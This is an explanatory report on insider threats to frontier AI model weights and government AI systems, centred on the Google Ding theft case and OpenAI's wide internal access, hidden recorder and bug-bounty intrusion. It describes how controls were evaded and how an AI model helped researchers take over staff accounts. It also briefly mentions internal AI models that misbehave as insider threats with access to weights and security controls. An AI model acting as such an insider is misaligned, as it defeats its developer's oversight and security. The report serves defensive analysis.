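# Insider threats and access-control failures in protecting frontier model weights and government AI systems

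## What is being protected, and what makes an insider different from an intruder

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems will misuse that access, handle it carelessly or lend it to somebody else. This now matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies hold models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build but fit on ordinary storage, and because governments and police forces run AI systems on sensitive records. Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that decide who may see, copy or change these models and records, and that log who does. It works best against outsiders, because it is designed to let employees and contractors through most of its checks.

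### Model weights

A large AI model's weights are a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs become useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run a model, describes them as the developer's accumulated investment in compact, executable form, which a competitor could reuse at negligible marginal cost. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but is a lot to send over a network unnoticed.

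Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. For the most powerful models, that cost runs to billions of dollars in computing infrastructure, staff and other investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report from December 2026. The thief also escapes the developer's request filters and the staff who watch for abusive accounts, since neither comes with the weights. Other safeguards are in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, and so are copied with them. But Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that any organisation holding a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour.

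Running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. For the same reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that the risk from openly released frontier models (the most capable of their time) will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. The same should hold for stolen models, so states and large companies are the most likely buyers, although someone with no hardware can still pass the file on.

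Once someone has copied a model's weights, nobody can recall the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, explains why for models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A hosting site can take such a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who stored the file or hosted it elsewhere still has it. The developer of a closed model can repair a flaw for all its users at once, but someone who holds a copy of the weights can ignore the repair. Theft may also go unnoticed, because copying leaves the original in place. Developers can embed a unique pattern in the weights to recognise a copy later, but the report lists making such marks survive modification as an open problem.

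Weights differ from the know-how that produced them, which includes the training code, the data and its preparation, the design of the computing systems, and the experience of what failed. Most companies that publish weights keep the code and datasets private. Someone who has only the weights can run and adapt the model today, but does not thereby learn how to build its successor. Turning know-how into a model takes chips, money and months, but the know-how stays useful for the next model, and employees carry much of it in their heads. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the theft of weights could erase years of technological advantage. That seems right at the time of the theft but less so a year later, when the stolen model has aged, unless the thief has used it to speed up their own research.

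A separate practice, distillation, is often confused with both. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that China-based companies collect the outputs of American models and use them to train different models. This may well harm the developer, but it does not give those companies the original model's weights.

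### Government AI systems

A government AI system consists of the model, the data it can reach, the accounts that give access to it, and the people who use those accounts. An agency that pays a company for access may have no weights to lose, because the company keeps them. But insiders can still do serious harm without taking the model, such as when an official pastes a confidential document into a public chatbot or an officer uses a camera network to follow a former partner.

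### One request, four steps

Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to copy a file of weights from the main storage system to another machine, in order to test a change to the software that runs the model. This routine request passes through four steps.

The engineer first proves her identity with a password and a hardware key, a small device she must have with her to log in. Together these are her credential. Someone guessing passwords from abroad would be stopped at this step. The engineer gets through because she is who she claims to be, but the check does not establish anything about her intentions.

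Next, the storage system checks whether her account has permission to read the file. Under least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its task requires, most accounts in the company would fail this check, including one an intruder had entered with a password stolen from the marketing department. Compartmentation limits access further by dividing sensitive material so that access to one part gives no access to the rest. Neither measure stops an engineer whose task requires the file. Permissions also tend to accumulate. People keep their old access when they change teams, or a manager opens a folder to everyone to avoid handling requests, and insiders can then read files they don't need without bypassing any controls.

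The third step limits use, since permission to read a file need not include permission to copy it elsewhere. The company can let the engineer run the model on company servers without letting her download it. It can require two-person authorization, in which a second authorized person must approve any copy. It can also set an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the network in a given time. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder with a valid stolen credential would need 200 days to take two terabytes. The engineer has advantages over the intruder. She may know how high the cap is and which routes it doesn't cover. The colleague who approves her request trusts her and perhaps approves dozens like it every week. If she administers the system, she may be able to raise the cap herself. A cap sized for weights also doesn't protect know-how, because a design document of a few pages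 is smaller than any workable limit.

The last step is recording and review. An audit log, a record of who did what, would list her account, the file, the time and the destination. A login from an unfamiliar country followed by a huge transfer would stand out. Her copy looks like the one she made last week, so a reviewer would have to know that no test was scheduled to see anything wrong. Even a prompt review happens after the copy has been made. A good record may help recover stolen money, but with stolen weights it can only support a prosecution, help close the gap and perhaps deter the next person. If nobody reviews the log routinely, it helps with none of this until someone has another reason to look.

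Tighter settings at the second and third steps would help, but broad access is partly a business decision. Brianna Rosen, a former senior official at the US National Security Council, said in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the Financial Times report, that restricting employees' access to sensitive information costs money and may slow development.

Organisations can also assess the person instead of the request. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British security think tank RUSI, groups the measures by when they apply. Vetting comes before the organisation trusts someone, monitoring and aftercare come once the person has access, and governance supports both. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that many of the field's customs have little solid evidence behind them, that practitioners struggle to find valid warning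 signs, and that the most skilled insiders may never be detected.

### Kinds of insider and kinds of harm

Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. This definition fits malicious insiders, but a wider sense of the word also covers careless, coerced and impersonated ones. A careless insider means no harm but might leave a password in shared code or take files home to finish work at the weekend. A coerced insider acts under threat, for instance to relatives abroad. An impersonated insider may have done no more than answer a convincing email, after which someone else uses their credential and the company's systems treat the intruder like the employee.

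*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts both contractors and employees as insiders, and allows that some may work with foreign governments or criminal groups.

The right remedy depends largely on the cause of the risk. Hardware keys prevent much impersonation, but they do not stop malicious insiders who have legitimate access. Training helps careless employees. Vetting during hiring cannot predict whether someone will threaten an employee three years later.

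Insider theft means taking a copy without authority, for oneself or someone else. Leakage means exposing material to people with no right to it, deliberately or by accident, whether or not anyone profits. Sale means exchanging a copy, or the use of an account, for money. A corrupt clerk, for example, can sell individual database searches without handing over the database. Sabotage means changing or damaging the asset, which requires permission to alter it, whereas theft requires only permission to read it. Delaney and colleagues give the example of someone poisoning the data used to train the next model, and note that the harm could compound over time and be hard to detect. They also describe misuse on the premises, since staff may work with versions of a model that lack the usual safety filters and could do harm with one without copying anything.

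AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with some independence, now raise the same question when they hold credentials. Martin and Mercer observe that their definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity". Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving models and human insiders as parallel threats because a company's internal models often have access to its code, security controls and weights.

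### Decay, corruption and bad luck

Institutional decay and corruption can both lead an organisation to lose control of sensitive tools. Institutional decay is the loss of an organisation's ability or will to enforce its own rules, because it has lost staff, pay, oversight or independence. Corruption is the use of entrusted power for private gain. Either can occur alone. A well-funded police force can employ an officer who takes bribes, and an agency that has lost half its security team can consist entirely of honest people.

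An investigator can find a vacant post or a late audit after almost any breach, so these signs of organisational decay prove little about the cause. To link the decay to the breach, the evidence should show that the decay came first and disabled a particular control, as when the staff who read the logs leave and nobody takes over the work. That control should also be one that would probably have stopped the breach or caught it early. The case is stronger if similar organisations that kept their staff avoided breaches, though such clear comparisons are rare.

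Evidence of corruption must show that someone with power over the access received a benefit in return for it, such as a payment, a favour or a promise. Low pay may be a motive, but it is not evidence of such an exchange. A clerk who leaks files out of anger has betrayed a trust but is not corrupt in this sense.

Bad luck is the better explanation when the controls were staffed and worked as intended but a very skilled attacker still got past them, or when somebody made a rare mistake that the organisation then found and repaired. Neglect is the better explanation when a rich young company never restricted access to its files, because there were no restrictions to decay.

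### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025, but they noted break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. Their finding does not cover leaks by people to whom a developer had given the weights.

A year later the finding appears to stand. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which leaves them exposed to the most capable states. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, and ynet noted that it contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. Alper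 mentions few known cases, without naming one, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a machine-translated Reuters story. She reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to five AI companies asking for data on every known attempt to reach their weights illegally.

The public probably would not learn of a theft of model weights, because the company would have to detect it and somebody would then have to disclose it. A company has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service that has obtained a model has every reason to do the same. California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as Delaney and colleagues note, but reporting an incident to the authorities does not make it public. Delaney and colleagues also recommend that companies send regulators the details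 of their insider defences in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help future thieves.

The lack of public cases is good evidence against a run of thefts in which the thief posts the weights online or sells them openly, but weak evidence against a few discreet thefts. If *d* is the chance that a company detects a theft and *p* is the chance that a detected theft becomes public, then *n* independent thefts all stay hidden from the public with probability (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. If both chances are 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, three thefts would all stay hidden about 75% of the time. When the thief posts the weights or sells them openly, the combined chance of exposure might be 90%, and three such thefts would all stay hidden one time in a thousand.

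It is equally weak support for the claim that quiet thefts are under way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reported the remark but gave no evidence for it. His claim is an allegation, which is much weaker evidence than a criminal charge and weaker still compared with an admission or a conviction. It is also only about the presence of spies, who may or may not have taken any weights.

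## Google: an engineer who copied AI secrets for a year

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files from the company's network to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026, so the evidence against him was tested in court, unlike the claim that Chinese spies have infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic. The files covered chips and supercomputing systems. They would help a company build machines for training models, but they did not include model weights, so nobody could have used them to run a Google model.

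### What he could reach and what he took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). His duties included improving the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that much of the industry uses for AI. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software, and about the models they supported. He also worked on tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself, according to The Wire China's account of the trial.

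Prosecutors said the engineer copied 1,255 documents, totaling roughly 14,000 pages. They claimed only 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The rest may have been confidential under Google's rules, but the criminal case did not depend on them.

### How the copying got past Google's controls

According to the indictment, Google gave access to the trade secrets only to employees whose duties related to the subject. But Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice. The guilty verdict doesn't settle which account is more accurate, because the law requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret. Some restrictions certainly worked, since Google's system blocked Ding from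 several documents he tried to open after he resigned. Stricter least-privilege access would probably have kept some of the chip designs from him, but he needed part of the material for his work.

To get the files out, Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the Notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to his personal account. Google had a data loss prevention system, software that checks for confidential material leaving the network. But it relied on details attached to each document, such as the author's identifier or the folder it came from, and pasting removed them, as Matt Linton of Google's security team testified. The uploads were also easy to miss among so many others. The Wire China reports that Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day.

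Cruder rules might have worked better. Google could have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal storage, which would have closed this route. It could have counted files, since Ding uploaded 129 on the first day, 21 May 2022, which is unusual whatever they contain. Many of the file names also matched internal code names for Google's most advanced chips, so a search for those names would have found them. An egress limit would have done nothing, because even at a megabyte per page, a high estimate, everything he uploaded comes to 14 gigabytes over a year.

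Ding's contract barred him from outside work that conflicted with Google's business. Such a rule depends on the employee disclosing the work or someone else noticing it, and Ding disclosed nothing. Less than a month after the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there for Rongshu. When Rongshu's chairman asked him about confidentiality at Google, Ding replied that once a person had left the job, it covered the documents but not knowledge. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for coordinating large numbers of AI chips.

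Searching public sources for employees' outside ventures could have exposed Ding, though only late. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan in Beijing at an event held by the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which then published a biography crediting him with building a huge computing platform at Google. Vetting before hiring would not have helped, because he joined Google three years before he began copying.

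Google's system was supposed to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal" when someone scanned an employee's badge in one place while the employee's account connected from another. In December 2023, an intern scanned Ding's badge at his California office on three days when he was in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch, but does not explain why. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office. The alarm may have gone off so often for people who were really at home that nobody took it seriously, but this is speculation. A guard comparing faces with badges would have stopped the intern. Google's cameras filmed her, and investigators discovered this once they had a reason to watch the footage.

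The monitoring system did catch one batch of 66 files, which Ding uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while still in China. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and Google suspected that he was about to leave and poach colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller noticed that the room was very dark and that Ding looked dishevelled. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and Fuller closed the case.

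This was the easiest chance that Google missed. Its logs already contained the previous year's uploads, and investigators found them as soon as they searched Ding's history three weeks later. A rule that every confirmed upload to a private account triggers a search of the employee's earlier transfers would have exposed the theft that day. Instead, Ding still had the files and downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Since he resigned on 26 December, he must have done so after signing the statement.

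Ding was caught because someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about the Beijing presentation in the last days of December 2023. Google suspended his account within about an hour but did not lock his laptop until the next morning, half an hour after he had deleted thousands of PDFs from it. The FBI recovered the files from his personal account. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, more than nineteen months after the first upload and the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

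Google had money, a staffed security team and written rules throughout, so none of this looks like institutional decay. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official, told The Wire China that Google's work on the insider threat was "horrific". That judgment seems harsh for the first uploads, which Ding had disguised, but fair for the December interview.

### Fourteen guilty verdicts, seven of them overturned

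Prosecutors sorted the 105 documents into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft of trade secrets and one count of economic espionage for each. After an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. Judge Vince Chhabria later upheld the theft verdicts and overturned the espionage verdicts.

| Category of trade secret | Theft count (guilty, upheld) | Espionage count (guilty, then acquitted) |
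|---|---|---|
| Internal specifications of the TPU chip | 1 | 8 |
| Design and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | 2 | 9 |
| Software that manages TPUs | 3 | 10 |
| Design and operation of GPU machines and systems | 4 | 11 |
| Software that manages GPUs | 5 | 12 |
| Chip component of Google's custom network card | 6 | 13 |
| Software for the network card | 7 | 14 |

The defence did not deny the copying. It argued mainly that the documents were not legally trade secrets, which must be secret, reasonably protected and valuable because they are secret. Ding's lawyers pointed to the 160,000 employees, a muddled labelling system and Google patents that had already made some of the technology public. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that one item marked confidential was a picture of a cartoon. The jury was unpersuaded,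 but the argument suggests that letting too many people read a company's secrets gives a thief a legal defence as well as making the secrets easier to steal.

Ding's lawyers also argued that he had kept the notes for himself and never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Prosecutors had no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone and relied on timing, telling the jury that he uploaded more documents when investors wanted more technical detail. Their experts testified that the material would let him skip large parts of designing an AI supercomputer, but a defence expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system from it. On intent, Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

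Economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Prosecutors had evidence that Ding courted such bodies by applying to a government talent programme in Shanghai and listing state-owned companies as prospective customers. But these dealings date from the autumn of 2023 or later, after the charged thefts had ended in April. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan from the start, and that he downloaded the files again in December. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, at a June hearing, Chhabria doubted that downloading files Ding had already stolen was the same crime, and said prosecutors had not presented the December download to the jury as theft. Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing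 AI secrets partially overturned* reports that he threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August for insufficient evidence. The case therefore proves theft for a private venture, but not a Chinese state operation.

Prosecutors sought a sentence of nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. On 1 September Chhabria imposed one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. This contrasts with the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling twelve days earlier, quoted in Law360's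 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Reports differ on the fine, which is $25,000 in Mint's article and $2,500 in Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked companies. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. However, the indictment describes an agreement Ding signed in November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus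 affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital.

### A departing engineer and an intern

Ding copied files for a year while he kept his job, but other employees may have only a few days between deciding to leave and losing their access. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned to join OpenAI. xAI's complaint alleges that he copied confidential material about its Grok models from his work laptop shortly before he resigned, and that he later admitted taking files. In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI to prevent harm while the dispute continued, without finding that he had stolen anything. If xAI's account is right, reviewing a departing employee's transfers a month later is too slow. A company would need to restrict downloads as soon as it learned that someone was leaving, and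 even that would miss copying done before the resignation.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. This is an employer's accusation, not a court's finding. Software that watches for files leaving the network does not stop this kind of sabotage. A company can instead keep interns out of other people's training runs, require a second person to approve changes, and save earlier versions so that it can undo the damage.

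### Whom the courts never see

Google caught Ding largely because he told a Beijing audience that he had helped build Google's computing platform and could replicate it, and someone reported this. Google had already closed its own inquiry, so if he had taken the same files to an ordinary job and kept quiet, he might never have been caught. Prosecutions therefore provide detailed evidence about the people companies catch, who may well be the more careless or boastful ones, but no evidence of how many others copied files undetected.

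## OpenAI: wide internal access and a hidden recorder

Google's written rules limited its trade secrets to the staff who needed them, even if far more people could open some of the documents. At OpenAI, anyone who could open the code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters for an investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Some staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. By the time the investigation appeared, outsiders had broken in at least three times, and the FBI had arrested an engineer on suspicion of bugging an executive conference room.

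### The 2023 break-in and the memo to the board

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's Slack, a workplace messaging service, and took details about GPT-4, the company's most advanced model at the time. OpenAI says the hacker reached only channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it suggests that staff had posted sensitive details where every employee could read them.

Digital Trends reported that OpenAI believed the hacker had acted alone, without ties to a foreign power, and did not consider the break-in a threat to national security. The public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

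In 2023, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the break-in, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the company had named the memo as a major reason, along with an accusation of leaking that he disputed. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo.

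No court has examined either account. OpenAI attributed the break-in to one person with no foreign ties, so it is poor evidence for the memo's claim about China. It better supports the narrower concern that a stranger who got past the login could learn about the company's main product without having to bypass any other control.

### How one account could read so much

OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo. A repository is a shared store of code files and the history of every change to them. Keeping most code in one place saves researchers a lot of time. Someone testing a new training method can find the code another team used last month, run it and change one part. When an engineer fixes a fault in a shared component, every project gets the fix at once. If the code were split across twenty repositories, the researcher would have to find out that the other team's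 code existed and then ask for permission to read it.

Permission to read usually covers a whole repository, so an engineer who needs one folder gets access to all the others, as does anyone who steals that engineer's credential. A company can check that each person needs something in the repository and still fall far short of least privilege.

The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred some would-be attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Suppose, for illustration, that a repository holds 20 million lines. An engineer who reads 500 lines an hour would need 40,000 hours, or about twenty working years. At ten tokens (word fragments) per line, an AI model would have to read 200 million tokens, which would cost $600 at $3 per million, and many copies of the model can share the work. A thief also rarely needs every line, and can ask an agent to find the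 parts that deal with a particular topic, such as preparing training data. If the thief first downloads the repository to a laptop, as engineers often do for ordinary work, the search itself leaves no trace in the company's logs.

OpenAI told Reuters that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including their weights. If so, someone who copied the entire monorepo still couldn't run an OpenAI model. But the staff complained mainly about exposed methods and project details, and OpenAI said only that "much" of its most sensitive work is held separately, so some of it may not be.

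In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a library of free software components that developers build into their own programs. They stole credentials from two OpenAI employees' devices and used them to reach a limited subset of the company's repositories, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI Confirms TanStack NPM Supply Chain Attack*. This limited access is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it divides its code, at least in part.

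In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into the monorepo. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and used Claude Opus 5, a model from its rival Anthropic. They combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in the company's own login system, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). This gave them authentication tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in. The tokens also worked for ChatGPT and for GitHub, which hosts the code, as Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*. Rai mentions one employee's ChatGPT account, whereas Reuters and The Hacker News report several.

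To prove that they had access, the researchers submitted a proposed change to the code. Such changes normally take effect only after someone else approves them, so this did not show that the researchers could sabotage anything. They did not explore sensitive material, so nobody outside the company knows what a real thief would have found. OpenAI thanked them and fixed the flaws. But the intrusion supports the staff's complaint, because the researchers started from a public forum and gained an employee's view of the company's main code repository.

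### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

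On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him. The allegations against him come from the criminal complaint and an 11-page memo in which prosecutors argued for keeping him in jail. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

The conference room had no camera when someone planted the device. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there, according to the complaint as reported in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added a camera, which filmed him entering the room on 5 October and looking behind the television. Security staff opened a bag he left unattended in another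 room that day and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

According to the complaint, Alfozan prepared by asking an AI workplace productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, calendars and where executives and outside partners met. Prosecutors also allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that would run continuously, allow live listening and encrypt its memory card. He then modified the device so that it could not exchange data with the television, according to the memo described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Investigators found photographs on his phone of at least one other concealed recorder and of equipment in other meeting rooms. They also found notes suggesting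 that he planned to collect the devices before he left the company.

Other searches concerned Saudi Arabia. Reuters reports from a court filing that Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives visiting the kingdom and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports that he also asked about meetings with HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company, and opened a folder named "Saudi Gov Docs". If these allegations are true, the tool made company documents easier to search, as AI agents do for a monorepo. An employee who might once have had to ask several colleagues, and make them curious, could type a question instead.

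Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact on WhatsApp, most recently on 5 October, with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to return to the kingdom and join an AI initiative there. Alfozan agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested. OpenAI paid him $385,000 a year and had granted him $2.2 million in equity, so financial hardship is an unlikely motive. When the FBI arrested him, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

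The government has not settled on a motive. In a filing quoted in NDTV's *US Court Orders Fired Saudi Engineer To Remain In Custody*, it suggests that Alfozan may have wanted to improve his business prospects, to aid a foreign government, or both. A job offer is different from a payment for recordings, and the charge against him includes no such payment.

His lawyers give an innocent explanation for much of this. They told the court that he had been a permanent resident since 2020, had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years and was close to becoming a US citizen, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. He was about to start parental leave, and his wife had to leave the country by 12 October because her work authorisation had ended. His lawyers said the electronic devices in his home monitored heat,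 water use and the cat's litter box. One of them called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to a Wall Street Journal article published by Mint. These explanations make the flight look less suspicious, but they don't account for the recorder in the bag, which his lawyers may address at trial.

### One charge, and the latest ruling

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with a single offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets, but officials presented the arrest as a national security matter from the first day.

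On 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, refused bail because he thought Alfozan might flee. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover any bond the court set, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. A bond covered by the consulate would have given Alfozan little financial reason to stay.

By late November, prosecutors had acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan must pay half, and three long-term friends guarantee the rest. He must also wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in Northern California. The trial is due to begin on 20 January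 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

At the same hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI, and that his computer held trade-secret material. This is consistent with the admission about theft, because an engineer may have confidential material for his work, and a theft charge would require proof that he took it to benefit himself or someone else.

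Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors say the OpenAI recordings come from throughout September. The device had been behind the television for only about two days, so most of the recordings must have another source. They could come from other hidden devices, which would make the case much more serious, or from meetings that Alfozan attended. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so their source could determine how useful the recordings are to the prosecution.

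OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, though the investigation was still under way. A recorder would not have been useful for taking any of these, but it captures what people say, including plans and results not yet written down. It also bypasses file controls because it needs no permission from a storage system and sends nothing over the company's network if its owner collects it by hand. Locks, cameras and regular searches of the room help defend against such a device. OpenAI had no camera in the room but found the recorder within about two days, which is fast compared with the nineteen months between Ding's first upload and the search of his home.

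The company says it used its own models to analyse the recorder and identify the employee who had planted it. The complaint describes questions typed into the company's internal tools, so those questions must also have left a record. An alert on repeated questions about where executives meet might have pointed to Alfozan before the recorder was planted, although assistants and event planners ask such questions every day.

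### Speed against secrecy

Several former employees told Reuters that the recorder's discovery did not surprise them. They thought OpenAI's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some who raised concerns with management came away believing that it cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

OpenAI answered the specific complaints more fully than the general one. Staff had worried about research documents on GitHub and Slack, and the company said it had since restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters' sources confirmed. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the sealed-off sandboxes where researchers test new models. OpenAI said it now does. Neither reply disputes the account of earlier years. Responding to the charge that management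 ignored the warnings, spokesperson Elana Widmann said that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job". The quick discovery of the recorder supports her claim, but the Hacktron intrusion does not, because outsiders found those flaws.

Five of the anonymous sources gave similar accounts, although people who leave a company over a disagreement tend to focus on its faults. OpenAI disputed how much the monorepo contained but did not deny that it existed. The company was growing and had money and security staff throughout, so neglect explains the wide access better than institutional decay does.

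There is a serious case for openness. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss unfinished work freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of that culture to attract researchers and encourage new ideas. Colleagues who can read each other's code also catch each other's mistakes. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries, reasoning that a company that slows down alone falls behind.

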